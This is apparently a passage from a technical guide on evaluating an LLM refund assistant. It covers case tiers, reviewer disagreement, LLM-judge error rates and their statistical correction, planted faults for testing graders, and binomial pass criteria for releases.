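| Missing context | The customer refers to a promise by staff, but the case omits that conversation | Adds the conversation to the case |
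| Labelling slip | A reviewer read "9 days" as "39 days" | Lets the reviewer correct the verdict |
| Real difference of judgement | Reviewers give different weight to an unproven hospital stay | Keeps the split on record |

In the first four situations, the team fixes the case or the verdict, and the reviewers label the case again. Only cases in the last situation belong in the contested tier.

Research on data labelling makes similar distinctions. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives "Berlin decided ..." as an example of an unclear task, because annotators may label Berlin as a place or an organisation unless the instructions cover cities that stand for governments. Its example of missing context is a text containing a reclaimed slur, where whether the text is hate speech depends on who wrote it. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) treats vague guidelines as a flaw in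 task design that clearer instructions can often fix, unlike ambiguity in the material itself.

According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), widespread disagreement among reviewers is more likely to mean that the task is ambiguous or impossible than that the reviewers made mistakes, yet managers often treat all labels with low agreement as errors. Retraining the shop's reviewers would not help them with the opened tea, because the policy doesn't settle that case.

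If a case depends on an earlier conversation with staff, it should include that conversation when the real assistant could look it up. Otherwise, including it would make the case easier than real life, so the reviewers should decide what a good employee would do without it. That may be to ask the customer for the missing information.

It is also hard to tell a missing policy from a real difference of judgement. The shop could end the argument about the coat returned on day 34 by requiring proof of every hospital stay, but it may prefer not to, because the exception exists for circumstances that a fixed rule would handle badly. So before the team calls a case contested, it should ask the policy's owner whether the shop wants a rule. If the owner decides to leave the matter to judgement, the policy allows for the disagreement, and the team can call the case contested.

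Slips are harder to find because a careless verdict can look like an unusual opinion. *VariErr NLI* (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences and explain each label. In a second round, they saw all the labels and explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each explanation made sense. They didn't have to agree on a single answer, so a minority view could survive if others found it reasonable. A shop can do the same with the reasons its reviewers wrote. If a reviewer no longer accepts their own explanation, the verdict was probably a slip. The second round of *VariErr NLI* took 7,732 judgements, so the shop may want to run a second round only for disputed cases.

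Reviewing annotators' answers can remove a lot of apparent disagreement. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic online comments, annotators answered several questions about each comment. They gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked answers that were different but equally correct, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. Most of the remaining disagreement was subjective, meaning that the annotators had read the comment differently but accepted the other reading as valid.

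Disagreement that remains after one round of repairs may still come from a vague rule. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* argues that such disagreement is real, partly because all five annotators gave different labels on only about 1% of samples, whereas unclear guidelines should have scattered the labels more widely. But a vague rule can also divide people into two camps. If half of the reviewers think that opened tea is "unused" and half don't, their votes will look just like a difference of values, so their written reasons are better evidence of why they disagree than the pattern of votes.

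The second vote should also include some cases that looked unanimous the first time. If the team rechecks only the disputed cases, it will remove those that were split by a reviewer's slip, but it will miss cases in the easy tier that reviewers actually disagree about. The team also needs fresh votes to measure how much reviewers disagree within a tier. Cases enter the contested tier because their first votes were split, so those votes will exaggerate the disagreement there. He et al. avoided this problem in one set of ratings by using three of the six raters to sort the items and the other three to measure agreement.

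### One expert or a panel

Collecting five opinions on every case is unusual. Anthropic asks only that two experts agree, and Husain and Shankar usually prefer a single expert, whom they call a "benevolent dictator".

Anthropic's rule is a sensible entry test for easy and clearly bad cases, since a good assistant can fail a case that has a hidden ambiguity. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found this kind of fault. If a task asks for a script without specifying where to save it, and the grader looks in only one place, a good script saved elsewhere will fail. Two experts who tried the task separately might well save the file in different places and notice the problem.

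But two matching votes are weak evidence that people in general agree. If informed people divide 70 to 30 on a case, two of them will still give the same verdict 58% of the time. Requiring five unanimous votes reduces that to 17%. The extra votes matter most for clearly bad cases, because the team may block a release over a single failure.

The main arguments for using one expert are speed and responsibility. With one expert, the team needs 500 verdicts instead of 2,500 and no meetings to reconcile them. Husain and Shankar suggest that a team that needs five experts to judge one interaction may have made its product too broad. They accept that organisations that are large or work across several cultures may need more than one annotator. Even then, they would have a domain expert decide any cases still disputed after the team has clarified its criteria.

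An expert's ruling settles a contested case only if staff act on it. Suppose the head of customer service rules that opened tea counts as unused. If the shop's staff follow the ruling from then on, it becomes policy. If it changes only the label in the test set, staff will keep disagreeing about opened tea, and the assistant's score on such cases will mostly measure how often it agrees with one manager.

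A single expert also cannot discover which cases are contested, because every case with one verdict looks settled. A small team with its first 50 cases can reasonably accept this limitation. A panel is worth the expense once the application makes discretionary decisions about many people, or when the team wants to set a separate criterion for contested cases. A team can also combine the two approaches by having the panel vote first and the expert then fill the policy gaps that the votes reveal.

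### Measuring difficulty by running systems

Reviewers can decide what should happen in a case, but they are poor judges of how difficult it will be for a language model. In Pall's study, the main annotator labelled 406 questions about Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard according to the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard, as it should have if the labels matched difficulty, for only 3 of the 12 models, and Pall attributes one of those declines to the scoring method.

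LLaMA-3.3-70B got 90.6% of the hard questions right but only 79.4% of the easy ones. Pall's explanation is that the hard questions often involved several documents but spelled out the connections between them, whereas many medium ones depended on a single subtle clause. In refund work, a two-line message containing "unless" may be harder for the assistant than a long complaint about six items.

A similar mismatch appears in GPQA Diamond. NIST estimated the questions' difficulty in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). These estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own labels, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work. Models and people may find different questions hard, or the writers may have misjudged how hard the questions were for people.

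The usual method for estimating difficulty from results is item response theory, which comes from the study of exams. Its simplest version gives each system an ability and each question a difficulty, and chooses the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When a system's ability equals a question's difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly. When its ability is 2 units higher, the chance is 88%. A more elaborate version also estimates how sharply each question separates strong systems from weak ones.

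Keller and colleagues use a related type of statistical model, which can also separate differences in difficulty between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. NIST compares two groups of reasoning questions on which the LLMs averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables of penguins, the LLMs were fairly consistent on any one question, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, more of the variation came from LLMs answering the same question right on one attempt and wrong on another. A team can fix the first kind of weakness by studying the hard questions, but inconsistency may affect almost any case.

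These methods need results from many systems. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) used 46 to 69 models per benchmark in its analyses. The methods also assume that questions are related only through the systems' overall ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that paraphrases and near-duplicates violate this assumption. Ten rewordings of the same gift-card request provide less evidence than ten independent requests, whatever statistical method the shop uses.

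The shop has only two versions of its assistant, too few to fit such a model. But it can run an earlier version ten times on each case and record how often it fails. It can also try several other language models with the same instructions and access to the same order records, to see whether a case is hard in general or only for one model.

A case that every system fails may be broken. According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the cause is more often a faulty task than an incapable model. Its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. One problem was that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991...". After Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, the score rose to 95%.

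Comparing strong and weak systems can help to tell hard cases from broken ones. On a hard case with a correct answer key, stronger systems usually do better. If the key is wrong, they may do worse, because they are more likely to give the right answer, which the key marks as wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this idea to the answers of 114 models to search seven benchmarks for bad labels. Of the questions their method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. A language model made those classifications by combining the opinions of several others, so the percentages may not be exact. But some of the errors are obvious. In one benchmark, a preferred answer included the claim that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

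### The sorting rule

Once the team has repaired its cases and measured their difficulty, it can sort each one by asking three questions in order:

1. **Severity.** Is there a response that would do serious harm, and do reviewers agree that the assistant must never give it? If so, the team names that response and puts the case in the clearly bad tier.
2. **Agreement.** If not, do reviewers still disagree about what the assistant should do? If so, the case is contested.
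3. **Difficulty.** If they agree, do working systems almost always pass? If so, the case is easy. If not, it is hard but settled, and it goes into a separate development set.

Severity comes first because starting with agreement or difficulty could misplace a dangerous case. Reviewers may all agree that the assistant must not reveal an address but disagree about what it should do instead, so sorting by agreement first would make the case contested. If difficulty came first, a case in which the assistant often leaked the address would go into the development set, where it could no longer block a release.

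The development set is for improving the assistant, and its results do not count toward the release gate. It resembles what Anthropic calls a capability evaluation, which starts with a low pass rate and gives the team something to work on. The easy tier serves as what Anthropic calls a regression evaluation, which checks that a system can still do what it did before and should have a pass rate close to 100%. Mixing hard but settled cases into the easy tier would make a new fault harder to notice.

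The shop could also use the development set to hide failures. Version B fails 12 of the 300 easy cases. If the shop decided afterwards that those 12 were "hard", it could move them there and report a perfect score on the remaining 288. To prevent this, the team should measure difficulty on earlier versions or other systems, and finish sorting before it tests the new release. It should also publish the development set's results next to the others, because customers will still send these requests. If the assistant usually gets them wrong, the shop can tell it to pass them to staff, and then test whether it does.

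### Sorting three refund requests

A customer wants a refund for a television sent to a different bank card from the one used to buy it. The shop's rules forbid this without exception, because it is a common way to steal money. Two reviewers would have the assistant offer a refund to the original card, and three would have it alert a member of staff. The case is still clearly bad, because all five agree that the assistant must not send the refund to the different card. The named response is a refund to any card other than the original.

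Neither refunding the coat returned on day 34 nor politely refusing would do serious harm, so the next question is whether the reviewers agree. They split three to two. Their reasons show that they all read the date correctly and understood the policy, and the policy's owner wants to keep the exception flexible, so the case is contested.

The last customer is returning two items out of five. The order cost 180 after a 10% discount, and the customer paid 50 with a gift card and 130 with a bank card. The returned items were listed at 80, so they cost 72 after the discount. The shop's policy is to split refunds in the same proportion as the original payment, so 20 goes back to the gift card and 52 to the bank card. A mistake would be annoying but easy to correct, and all five reviewers agree on the figures. However, an earlier version of the assistant got them right in only four runs out of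 ten. After checking that the grader accepts "52" as well as "52.00", the team puts the case in the development set.

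## Checking the grader on each tier

The results for each tier are only as good as the verdicts behind them. The figures for the refund assistant have so far assumed that every verdict was right. Suppose the shop instead let an LLM judge grade version B on the 400 easy and clearly bad cases, and people then checked all of its verdicts:

| Tier | Real failures the judge caught | Good responses the judge passed |
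|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 of 12 | 284 of 288 |
| Clearly bad | 4 of 8 | 92 of 92 |

The judge was right about 392 of the 400 responses, or 98%. But it missed four of the eight forbidden responses, so without the human check the shop would have reported only four. Overall accuracy is high because most responses are good and the judge rarely marks a good one as a failure.

### The two error rates

Checking a judge requires two figures, the share of real failures it flags (the catch rate) and the share of good responses it passes. In an example from hamel.dev, the judge catches eight of the 10 failures that people found, so its catch rate is 80%. It passes 95 of 100 good outputs and wrongly flags the other five, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. Statisticians call the two figures sensitivity and specificity, but which is which depends on whether "positive" means a failure or a correct response,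 and papers on LLM judges differ on this.

A judge can do very well on good outputs and still miss most of the bad ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If nearly all the feedback in a test set were valid, a judge like this would look accurate while letting through more than three quarters of the invalid feedback.

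The rates also change with the material. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judges by Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags good and bad responses equally often. When Google's Gemma 4 31B graded answers from two smaller models, its J was 0.64 and 0.67 on maths questions, but 0.18 and 0.53 on biology questions. A shop therefore cannot assume that rates measured on kettle refunds hold for leaked addresses, or that rates measured on version A hold for version B.

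### Labelled examples for the check

To measure the two rates, the team needs responses that people have already labelled as pass or fail, and the choice of labellers matters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Making the judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. For the refund assistant, the labels should come from people who know the returns policy, such as the reviewers who sorted the cases.

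The examples used to check the judge also have to be new to it. Each time the team rewrites the judge's instructions to fix a disagreement, it fits the judge more closely to the examples it already has, so results on those examples overstate how well the judge works. For each type of failure, hamel.dev recommends labelling 100 to 200 examples and dividing them into three sets. The team can put 10% to 20% of the examples in the judge's instructions and use another 40% to 45% to refine the wording. It keeps the rest for one final test, ideally with 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures.

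A sample of 40 failures is enough to identify a poor judge, but too small to measure a good one precisely. If a judge catches 32 of the 40, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 91%.

Human reviewers also miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two people separately reviewed 80 of its conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. When a judge disagrees with a label, someone should therefore recheck the response before counting the disagreement as the judge's mistake.

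### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose 2% of the assistant's responses are real failures, and the judge catches 80% of failures and correctly passes 95% of good responses. Out of 1,000 responses, 20 are failures, and the judge flags 16 of them. The other 980 are good, and the judge wrongly flags 49 of those. In total it flags 65 responses, or 6.5%, which is more than three times the true failure rate, and about three quarters of those flags are false alarms.

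This judge grades 94.7% of the responses correctly. A judge that passed everything would grade 98% correctly, which is another reason not to choose a judge by its accuracy.

False alarms also make good and mediocre versions look more alike. On the easy tier, version A fails 3 of 300 cases and version B fails 12. The same judge would flag about 17 of A's responses and 24 of B's, so their pass rates of 99% and 96% would appear as 94% and 92%.

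For less accurate systems, the bias can be in the opposite direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that wrongly passes 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly fails 10% of correct ones. This judge would score a system that is right half the time at 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time at 84%. Its raw scores are too high for systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above it.

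### Correcting the failure rate

If the team knows the judge's two rates, it can work backwards from the share of flagged responses. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the version for failure rates in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), it is:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

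For the judge above:

(0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02

The numerator subtracts the flags that the judge would raise even if every response were good. Dividing by the denominator, Youden's J, scales up the remainder to account for the failures that the judge missed.

The formula becomes unstable when the two rates in its denominator are close. If a judge catches 40% of failures and raises false alarms on 30% of good responses, the denominator is 0.10, so an error of one point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 10 points. With the better judge, the same error moves it by only 1.3 points. If the two rates are equal, the judge's flags carry no information about which responses are failures, and the formula divides by zero.

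The rate of rare failures is hard to estimate even with a good judge, because the estimate depends on a small difference between two small numbers. If the shop had measured the false-alarm rate as 6% instead of 5%, the formula would give a failure rate of 0.7%, and at 7% it would give a negative rate.

Lee and colleagues show how to calculate the uncertainty. Let p be the flagged share of n responses, r the corrected failure rate, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. If people labelled F failures and G good responses to measure the judge, the variance of r is approximately:

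[p(1 − p)/n + r² × c(1 − c)/F + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/G] / (c − f)²

When r is 0.02, the formula multiplies the uncertainty in the catch rate by 0.0004 and the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate by 0.96, so nearly all the uncertainty in the estimated failure rate comes from the false-alarm rate. With 50 labelled failures and 100 labelled good responses, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from zero to nearly 8%, however many responses the judge graded. Narrowing the interval to between 0.7% and 3.3% would take about 2,000 labelled good responses.

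Having people check the flagged responses often takes less work. In the example, they would check 65 responses and confirm 16 failures. Dividing 16 by the 80% catch rate gives 20 failures in 1,000, or 2%, without using the false-alarm rate.

The correction also assumes that the judge's two rates are the same throughout the material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its own analysis, which measured a judge's rates on 164 labelled pairs of items and applied them to 65,704 pairs. The assumption is riskiest when a team compares two systems. In Fiedler's biology example, applying the rates measured on one model to the other produced a confident estimate that the wrong model was better.

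No correction can help if the grader flags nothing, because the formula then gives a failure rate of zero or less, whatever the catch rate. Zhang and colleagues looked at 100 conversations in which the ordering assistant's automatic release check had found no failures, and people confirmed 23 separate defects in them.

### Judges and split human opinion

All these calculations assume that each response has a correct verdict. Lee and colleagues state that they treat human disagreement as absent or already resolved. This assumption suits the easy and clearly bad tiers, but not the contested one. Two studies published in 2026 measured how well LLM judges perform as human agreement falls.

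*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduces UPHELD, a collection of conversations. Professional script writers wrote dialogues on everyday matters, such as choosing a phone or cancelling a subscription, and language models wrote their own version of the next reply at each turn. Five people then compared each model's reply with the writer's, without knowing which was which. They rated how similar the two were in information and in style, and whether the model's reply was a reasonable way to continue. All five gave the same rating on only about a quarter of the items.

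The researchers grouped the items by how many people chose the most common rating and measured how often an LLM judge matched that rating. One version of the judge answered yes or no, and another used a scale from 1 to 5.

| People who agreed | Individual people | Yes/no judge | 1-to-5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.47 | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

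The yes/no judge looks much better partly because it has only two answers to choose from. Its scores fell slightly in all three groups when it was asked to explain its verdicts. The unanimous group probably also contains many obvious items. As a check, the researchers included some random replies and rewordings of the writer's own reply, and people agreed most about those.

In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in translation. Three people and seven language models compared pairs of Chinese translations of the same English sentence. On each of three criteria, they chose the better translation or called a tie. The table shows how often, on average, the models agreed with the human majority when that majority preferred one translation.

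| Criterion | All three people agreed | Two of three agreed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the original | 57.6% | 43.4% | 14.2 points |
| Fluency | 68.2% | 56.6% | 11.6 points |
| Consistency of style | 63.8% | 57.3% | 6.5 points |

The most disputed pairs are missing, because the researchers discarded any on which the three people gave three different answers.

These drops could mean that judges are weak on difficult cases, or that the cases have no single right answer. Some drop is unavoidable, however good the model is. If informed people divide 70 to 30 on a case, a panel of five will by chance side with the less popular view about 16% of the time. Even a judge that always picked the more popular view would match the panel on only 84% of such cases. A judge that voted like a randomly chosen informed person would match it on 63%.

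But the judges were also weak where people agreed. The models in the translation study missed about a third or more of the verdicts that all three people shared, so human disagreement can't explain those misses. Swapping the order of the two translations changed more than 30% of the models' verdicts, about as often on unanimous pairs as on split ones. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

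The choice of categories also affects how often a grader agrees with experts. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), people and an LLM judge classified what a model did with its original claim after a user disagreed. With four categories, the judge matched 44.9% of the verdicts on which two experts agreed. When the researchers merged the categories into "kept the claim" and "dropped the claim", it matched 85.2%.

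A better model or a simpler question can fix a judge that fails on settled cases. On contested cases, however, agreement with the majority shows only how much the judge tends to side with the larger group, so low agreement doesn't show that the judge is bad.

### Testing the grader with deliberately bad outputs

A team needs failing responses to measure the grader's catch rate. Versions A and B gave nine forbidden responses between them, which is far too few. The shop can make more by taking good responses and changing one detail in each, such as the card that receives the refund. The grader should pass the original and fail the altered copy.

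Even one bad output can reveal a broken grader. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a small model scored 100% on trivia questions, which surprised the researchers because they had read some of its wrong answers. The judge had marked those answers "INCORRECT", but the software that read the verdicts searched for "CORRECT" first and found it inside "INCORRECT", so it counted every failure as a pass.

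More often, a grader catches some kinds of fault and misses others. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) planted a different error in each of seven copies of a finished project. LLM graders gave the original an average mark of 95%. The only error that lowered the marks substantially was a script that generated random numbers and presented them as official earthquake data. The graders hardly reacted to a headline that misstated the main finding, or to a test script that tested nothing.

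*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in records of AI agents doing clinical tasks and compared three kinds of grader. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults, but it passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A set of coded rules caught 71%, a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The rules also flagged nine of 587 unaltered runs that the benchmark's grader had passed. In those nine, the agent correctly ordered nothing but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. A refund assistant that pays the right customer without checking their identity makes the same kind of mistake.

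The planted failures should go through the whole release check, not only the judge. In the coffee-ordering system, the judge flagged many of the problems. Over 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice. The release check did not use any of the three scores, and failed a conversation only if the software crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues generated their test conversations and included many of the types that this system handled worst, so the share of missed defects would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic. A single planted failure would still have shown that the judge's scores had no effect on the release check, whatever the traffic.

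Planted faults measure the catch rate only for similar faults, so they should range from obvious to subtle, and some should depend on an earlier part of the conversation. One customer in the coffee study asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the assistant to confirm the order anyway. A judge that reads only the last reply cannot tell whether the cart contains milk.

### Which grader to use on each tier

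For clearly bad cases, the shop should start with code, which Anthropic's documentation calls the fastest and most reliable way to grade. A few lines of code can catch a refund to the wrong card by comparing the payment record with the original purchase. Code can also search a reply for the customer's address, but it will miss a description like "the blue house opposite the station", so an LLM judge should read the replies too. The shop should flag a response if either the code or the judge finds a problem.

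People should then check every flagged response on this tier. With 100 cases and a false-alarm rate of 5%, they would check about five false alarms per run, which is little work given that one confirmed failure may block a release. Checking flags does not reveal the failures that the graders missed, so people should also read a random sample of the responses that passed. Missed failures matter most when a run appears to have no failures, and the pass criterion for this tier has to allow for them.

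On easy cases, code can check anything in the shop's records, such as whether the kettle refund went through and for how much. A judge that has passed its final test can grade the rest. hamel.dev advises using a separate judge for each type of failure and giving each judge only the information it needs, because extra material can make its grading worse. For a refund, that might be the conversation, the order record and the relevant policy rule. If the shop also has people check the flags on this tier, they will read about 17 responses for version A and 24 for version B.

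People should grade the contested cases. A majority vote among several LLM judges is no substitute, because the judges share too many mistakes, as Kohli's nine models did. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors among copies of the same model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

LLM judges can still help find cases that need human attention. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of riddles from many cultures, two people disagreed about whether an answer was right in 27% of the cases where two LLM judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate when the judges agreed. When two judges disagree about a refund that the shop has filed as easy, a reviewer should look at the case again, although people will probably agree on most of these cases.

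## Pass criteria for easy cases

The refund assistant should pass nearly all of its 300 easy cases, but the shop should not require a perfect score. A workable criterion is to accept a version with no more than 4 confirmed failures. Version A meets this criterion with 3 failures, and version B misses it with 12.

### Why a failure on an easy case says more

In Anthropic's terms, the easy tier is a regression suite, which should pass almost every time, and the development set is a capability suite, which starts with a low pass rate. Once an agent reliably passes a task, the team can move that task from the capability suite to the regression suite. For example, an earlier version of the assistant correctly split the refund between a gift card and a bank card in only four runs out of ten. That case can join the easy tier when the assistant almost always gets it right.

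A failure in a regression suite usually means that something has broken. Suppose one new version in 100 breaks the function that a case tests, and a broken version always fails the case. A working assistant fails the gift-card case six times in ten, so a failure there raises the chance of a fault only from 1% to 1.7%. But if a working assistant fails the kettle refund case once in 200 runs, a single failure there raises the chance of a fault from 1% to 67%.

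Course material from Anthropic describes an insurer's coding agent whose instruction file has a line that forbids logging the full contents of requests or replies. Someone shortens the file and drops that line, which looks safe because other checks already keep fields marked as personal data out of the logs. In the next test run, the agent writes code that logs a whole reply, including a made-up customer's name and phone number in a free-text field that nobody had marked. One of nine checks fails. The test output shows which case failed and the offending log entry, so the reviewer can see what went wrong and restore the line.

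Some failures come from mistakes in the test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited errors on six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of them to mistakes in the benchmarks. The shop should have a person check the case, the grader's verdict and the conversation before counting a failure. With a limit of four failures, an LLM judge's false alarms alone could make a good version fail.

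### How many failures to allow

A version that passes each easy case with probability 0.995 has a 22% chance (0.995³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. A rule that required a perfect run would reject this very good version nearly four times out of five. The team would soon start rerunning the test until it passed, or deleting cases that caused failures.

To set a better limit, the team first chooses two pass rates, one it wants to accept almost every time and one it wants to reject almost every time. The choice depends on the consequences of failures. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 easy requests a month, and its staff can correct 50 mistakes a month but not 300. A 99.5% pass rate would mean about 50 failures, and a 97% pass rate would mean about 300.

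The team then works out how often each version would stay within a given limit. If each of n cases fails with probability p, the chance of exactly i failures is:

C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. Adding up the results for zero, one, two, three and four failures gives the chance of staying within a limit of four. Most spreadsheets have a binomial function that does this in one step. For 300 cases, the chances of acceptance are:

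| Failures allowed | True pass rate 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 81% | 42% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 98% | 82% | 28% | 5% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 97% | 61% | 20% |

With a limit of four failures, the shop would accept the good version 98% of the time and the poor one about 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to three would increase the chance of rejecting the good version from 2% to about 7%, while raising it to five would increase the chance of accepting the poor one to about 11%. For versions of intermediate quality, the result would still depend heavily on chance, and only adding more cases can reduce that.

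Version B is far outside the limit. A version with a true pass rate of 99.5% would fail 12 or more cases less than once in a million tests. Version A is within the limit, but three failures in 300 are compatible with a true pass rate from about 97.1% to 99.8%, so the result does not prove that A's true pass rate is 99.5%. The criterion only controls how often the shop will accept a poor version or reject a good one.

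Small test sets can't reliably separate the 99.5% version from the 97% version. With 50 cases and no failures allowed, the shop would reject the 99.5% version 22% of the time and accept the 97% version 22% of the time. Anthropic's course material describes a suite of 20 to 50 tasks that runs every night and whenever someone changes the agent's instructions. Every task has to pass, although Anthropic says a suite of that size may set a lower threshold. If all 50 tasks had to pass and a healthy agent passed each one 99.5% of the time, the suite would still fail on about three nights in every two weeks.

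The formula also assumes that cases fail independently, but real failures tend to cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed the names and numbers in grade-school maths problems to make about 100,000 variants of each. One problem asks how many blue golf balls a juggler has. Of the variants that OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b got wrong, 82% had two sevenths as the blue fraction. In one of these, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

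The shop should count rewordings of the same request as one case, since a single fault could make them all fail. It should also read any failures within the limit, in case they share a cause.

### When to run a case more than once

A single run can't show whether a failure will happen again. For example, two versions of an application might both pass 99% of 300 easy cases on average. If one always fails the same three cases, it has three specific faults to fix. If the other has a 1% chance of failing each case, it is slightly unreliable on all of them. Either version would show about three failures in a single run.

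Their pass^k scores differ, because pass^k counts a case as passed only if all k trials succeed. The first version's pass^10 is still 99%, while the second's is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. Some reports instead use pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k trials. At a 75% success rate per trial, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. Pass@k makes sense for a programmer who can try several suggestions and keep the one that works, but not for a customer waiting for a refund.

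A team can estimate pass^k for a case by running it n times, counting the c successes, and dividing C(c, k) by C(n, k). Suppose a case passes five runs out of six, and the team wants pass^4. There are 15 ways to choose four runs out of six, and five of them avoid the failed run, so the estimate is 5/15, or 33%.

Repeated trials cost money, and running the easy tier ten times would take 3,000 conversations. If the shop only wants a better estimate of the average pass rate, it would learn more from new cases, because repeated runs of the same case tend to give the same result. It makes more sense to rerun only the cases that failed. Running version A's three failures ten times each takes 30 conversations and shows which ones fail consistently.

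These reruns are for diagnosis and should not replace the first verdict. If the shop counted a case as passed whenever a second attempt succeeded, it would be measuring pass@2.

Running the whole tier several times is worthwhile after a major change, such as a new model. *Beyond accuracy* reports on tests of twelve language models for automating medical assessments, with three runs per model. Several models were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed completely on at least one run, so a single good run would have placed them among the best.

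Repeating each test also helps when the software around the assistant is unreliable. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents three times on each task and simulated faults, such as timeouts, in their tools. The faults hardly changed the share of tasks that an agent completed at least once, but they lowered the share that it completed all three times by up to 24 percentage points. A refund assistant may be just as inconsistent when the order lookup is slow.

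### Comparing versions case by case

Two versions can have the same total and fail different cases. Suppose version A passes 297 easy cases, and its three failures all involve orders with two delivery addresses. The shop fixes that problem, but the new version fails three gift-card refunds that version A passed. The total is still 297, but a list of the cases whose results changed would show three repairs and three regressions.

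Such a list also gives stronger statistical evidence than the totals. Only cases that one version passes and the other fails help show which is better. If version B fails the same three easy cases as version A and nine more, all nine differences favour A. If the versions were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either one, and all nine would favour the same version only 0.4% of the time. If the totals were the same but the versions had no failures in common, the differences would split 12 to 3, and equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.

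Some differences between the old and new versions' results may be due to chance. If each case has a 1% chance of failing, about six of the 300 results will differ between two runs of the same version. Before calling a difference a regression, the shop should rerun the cases that differ, perhaps five times on each version. Rerunning 15 cases this way takes 150 conversations. If the old version passes a case all five times and the new one fails it all five times, the change is almost certainly a regression.

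### How often strong models fail simple tasks

For years, even the best models often failed simple tasks, which would have made a standard close to 100% unfair. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method modelled on software unit tests that uses many simple sentences to test one skill at a time. They applied it to commercial sentiment analysis services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which failed between 90% and 100% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Research models that scored above 90% on a standard benchmark also had serious weaknesses.

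Larger language models did not immediately become reliable on easy questions. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. They graded the questions by how hard people expected them to be. Newer models got more answers right, but GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% on even the easiest questions. The researchers found almost no level of difficulty at which users could count on a correct answer, except from GPT-4 on science questions. The study did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and have since become standard.

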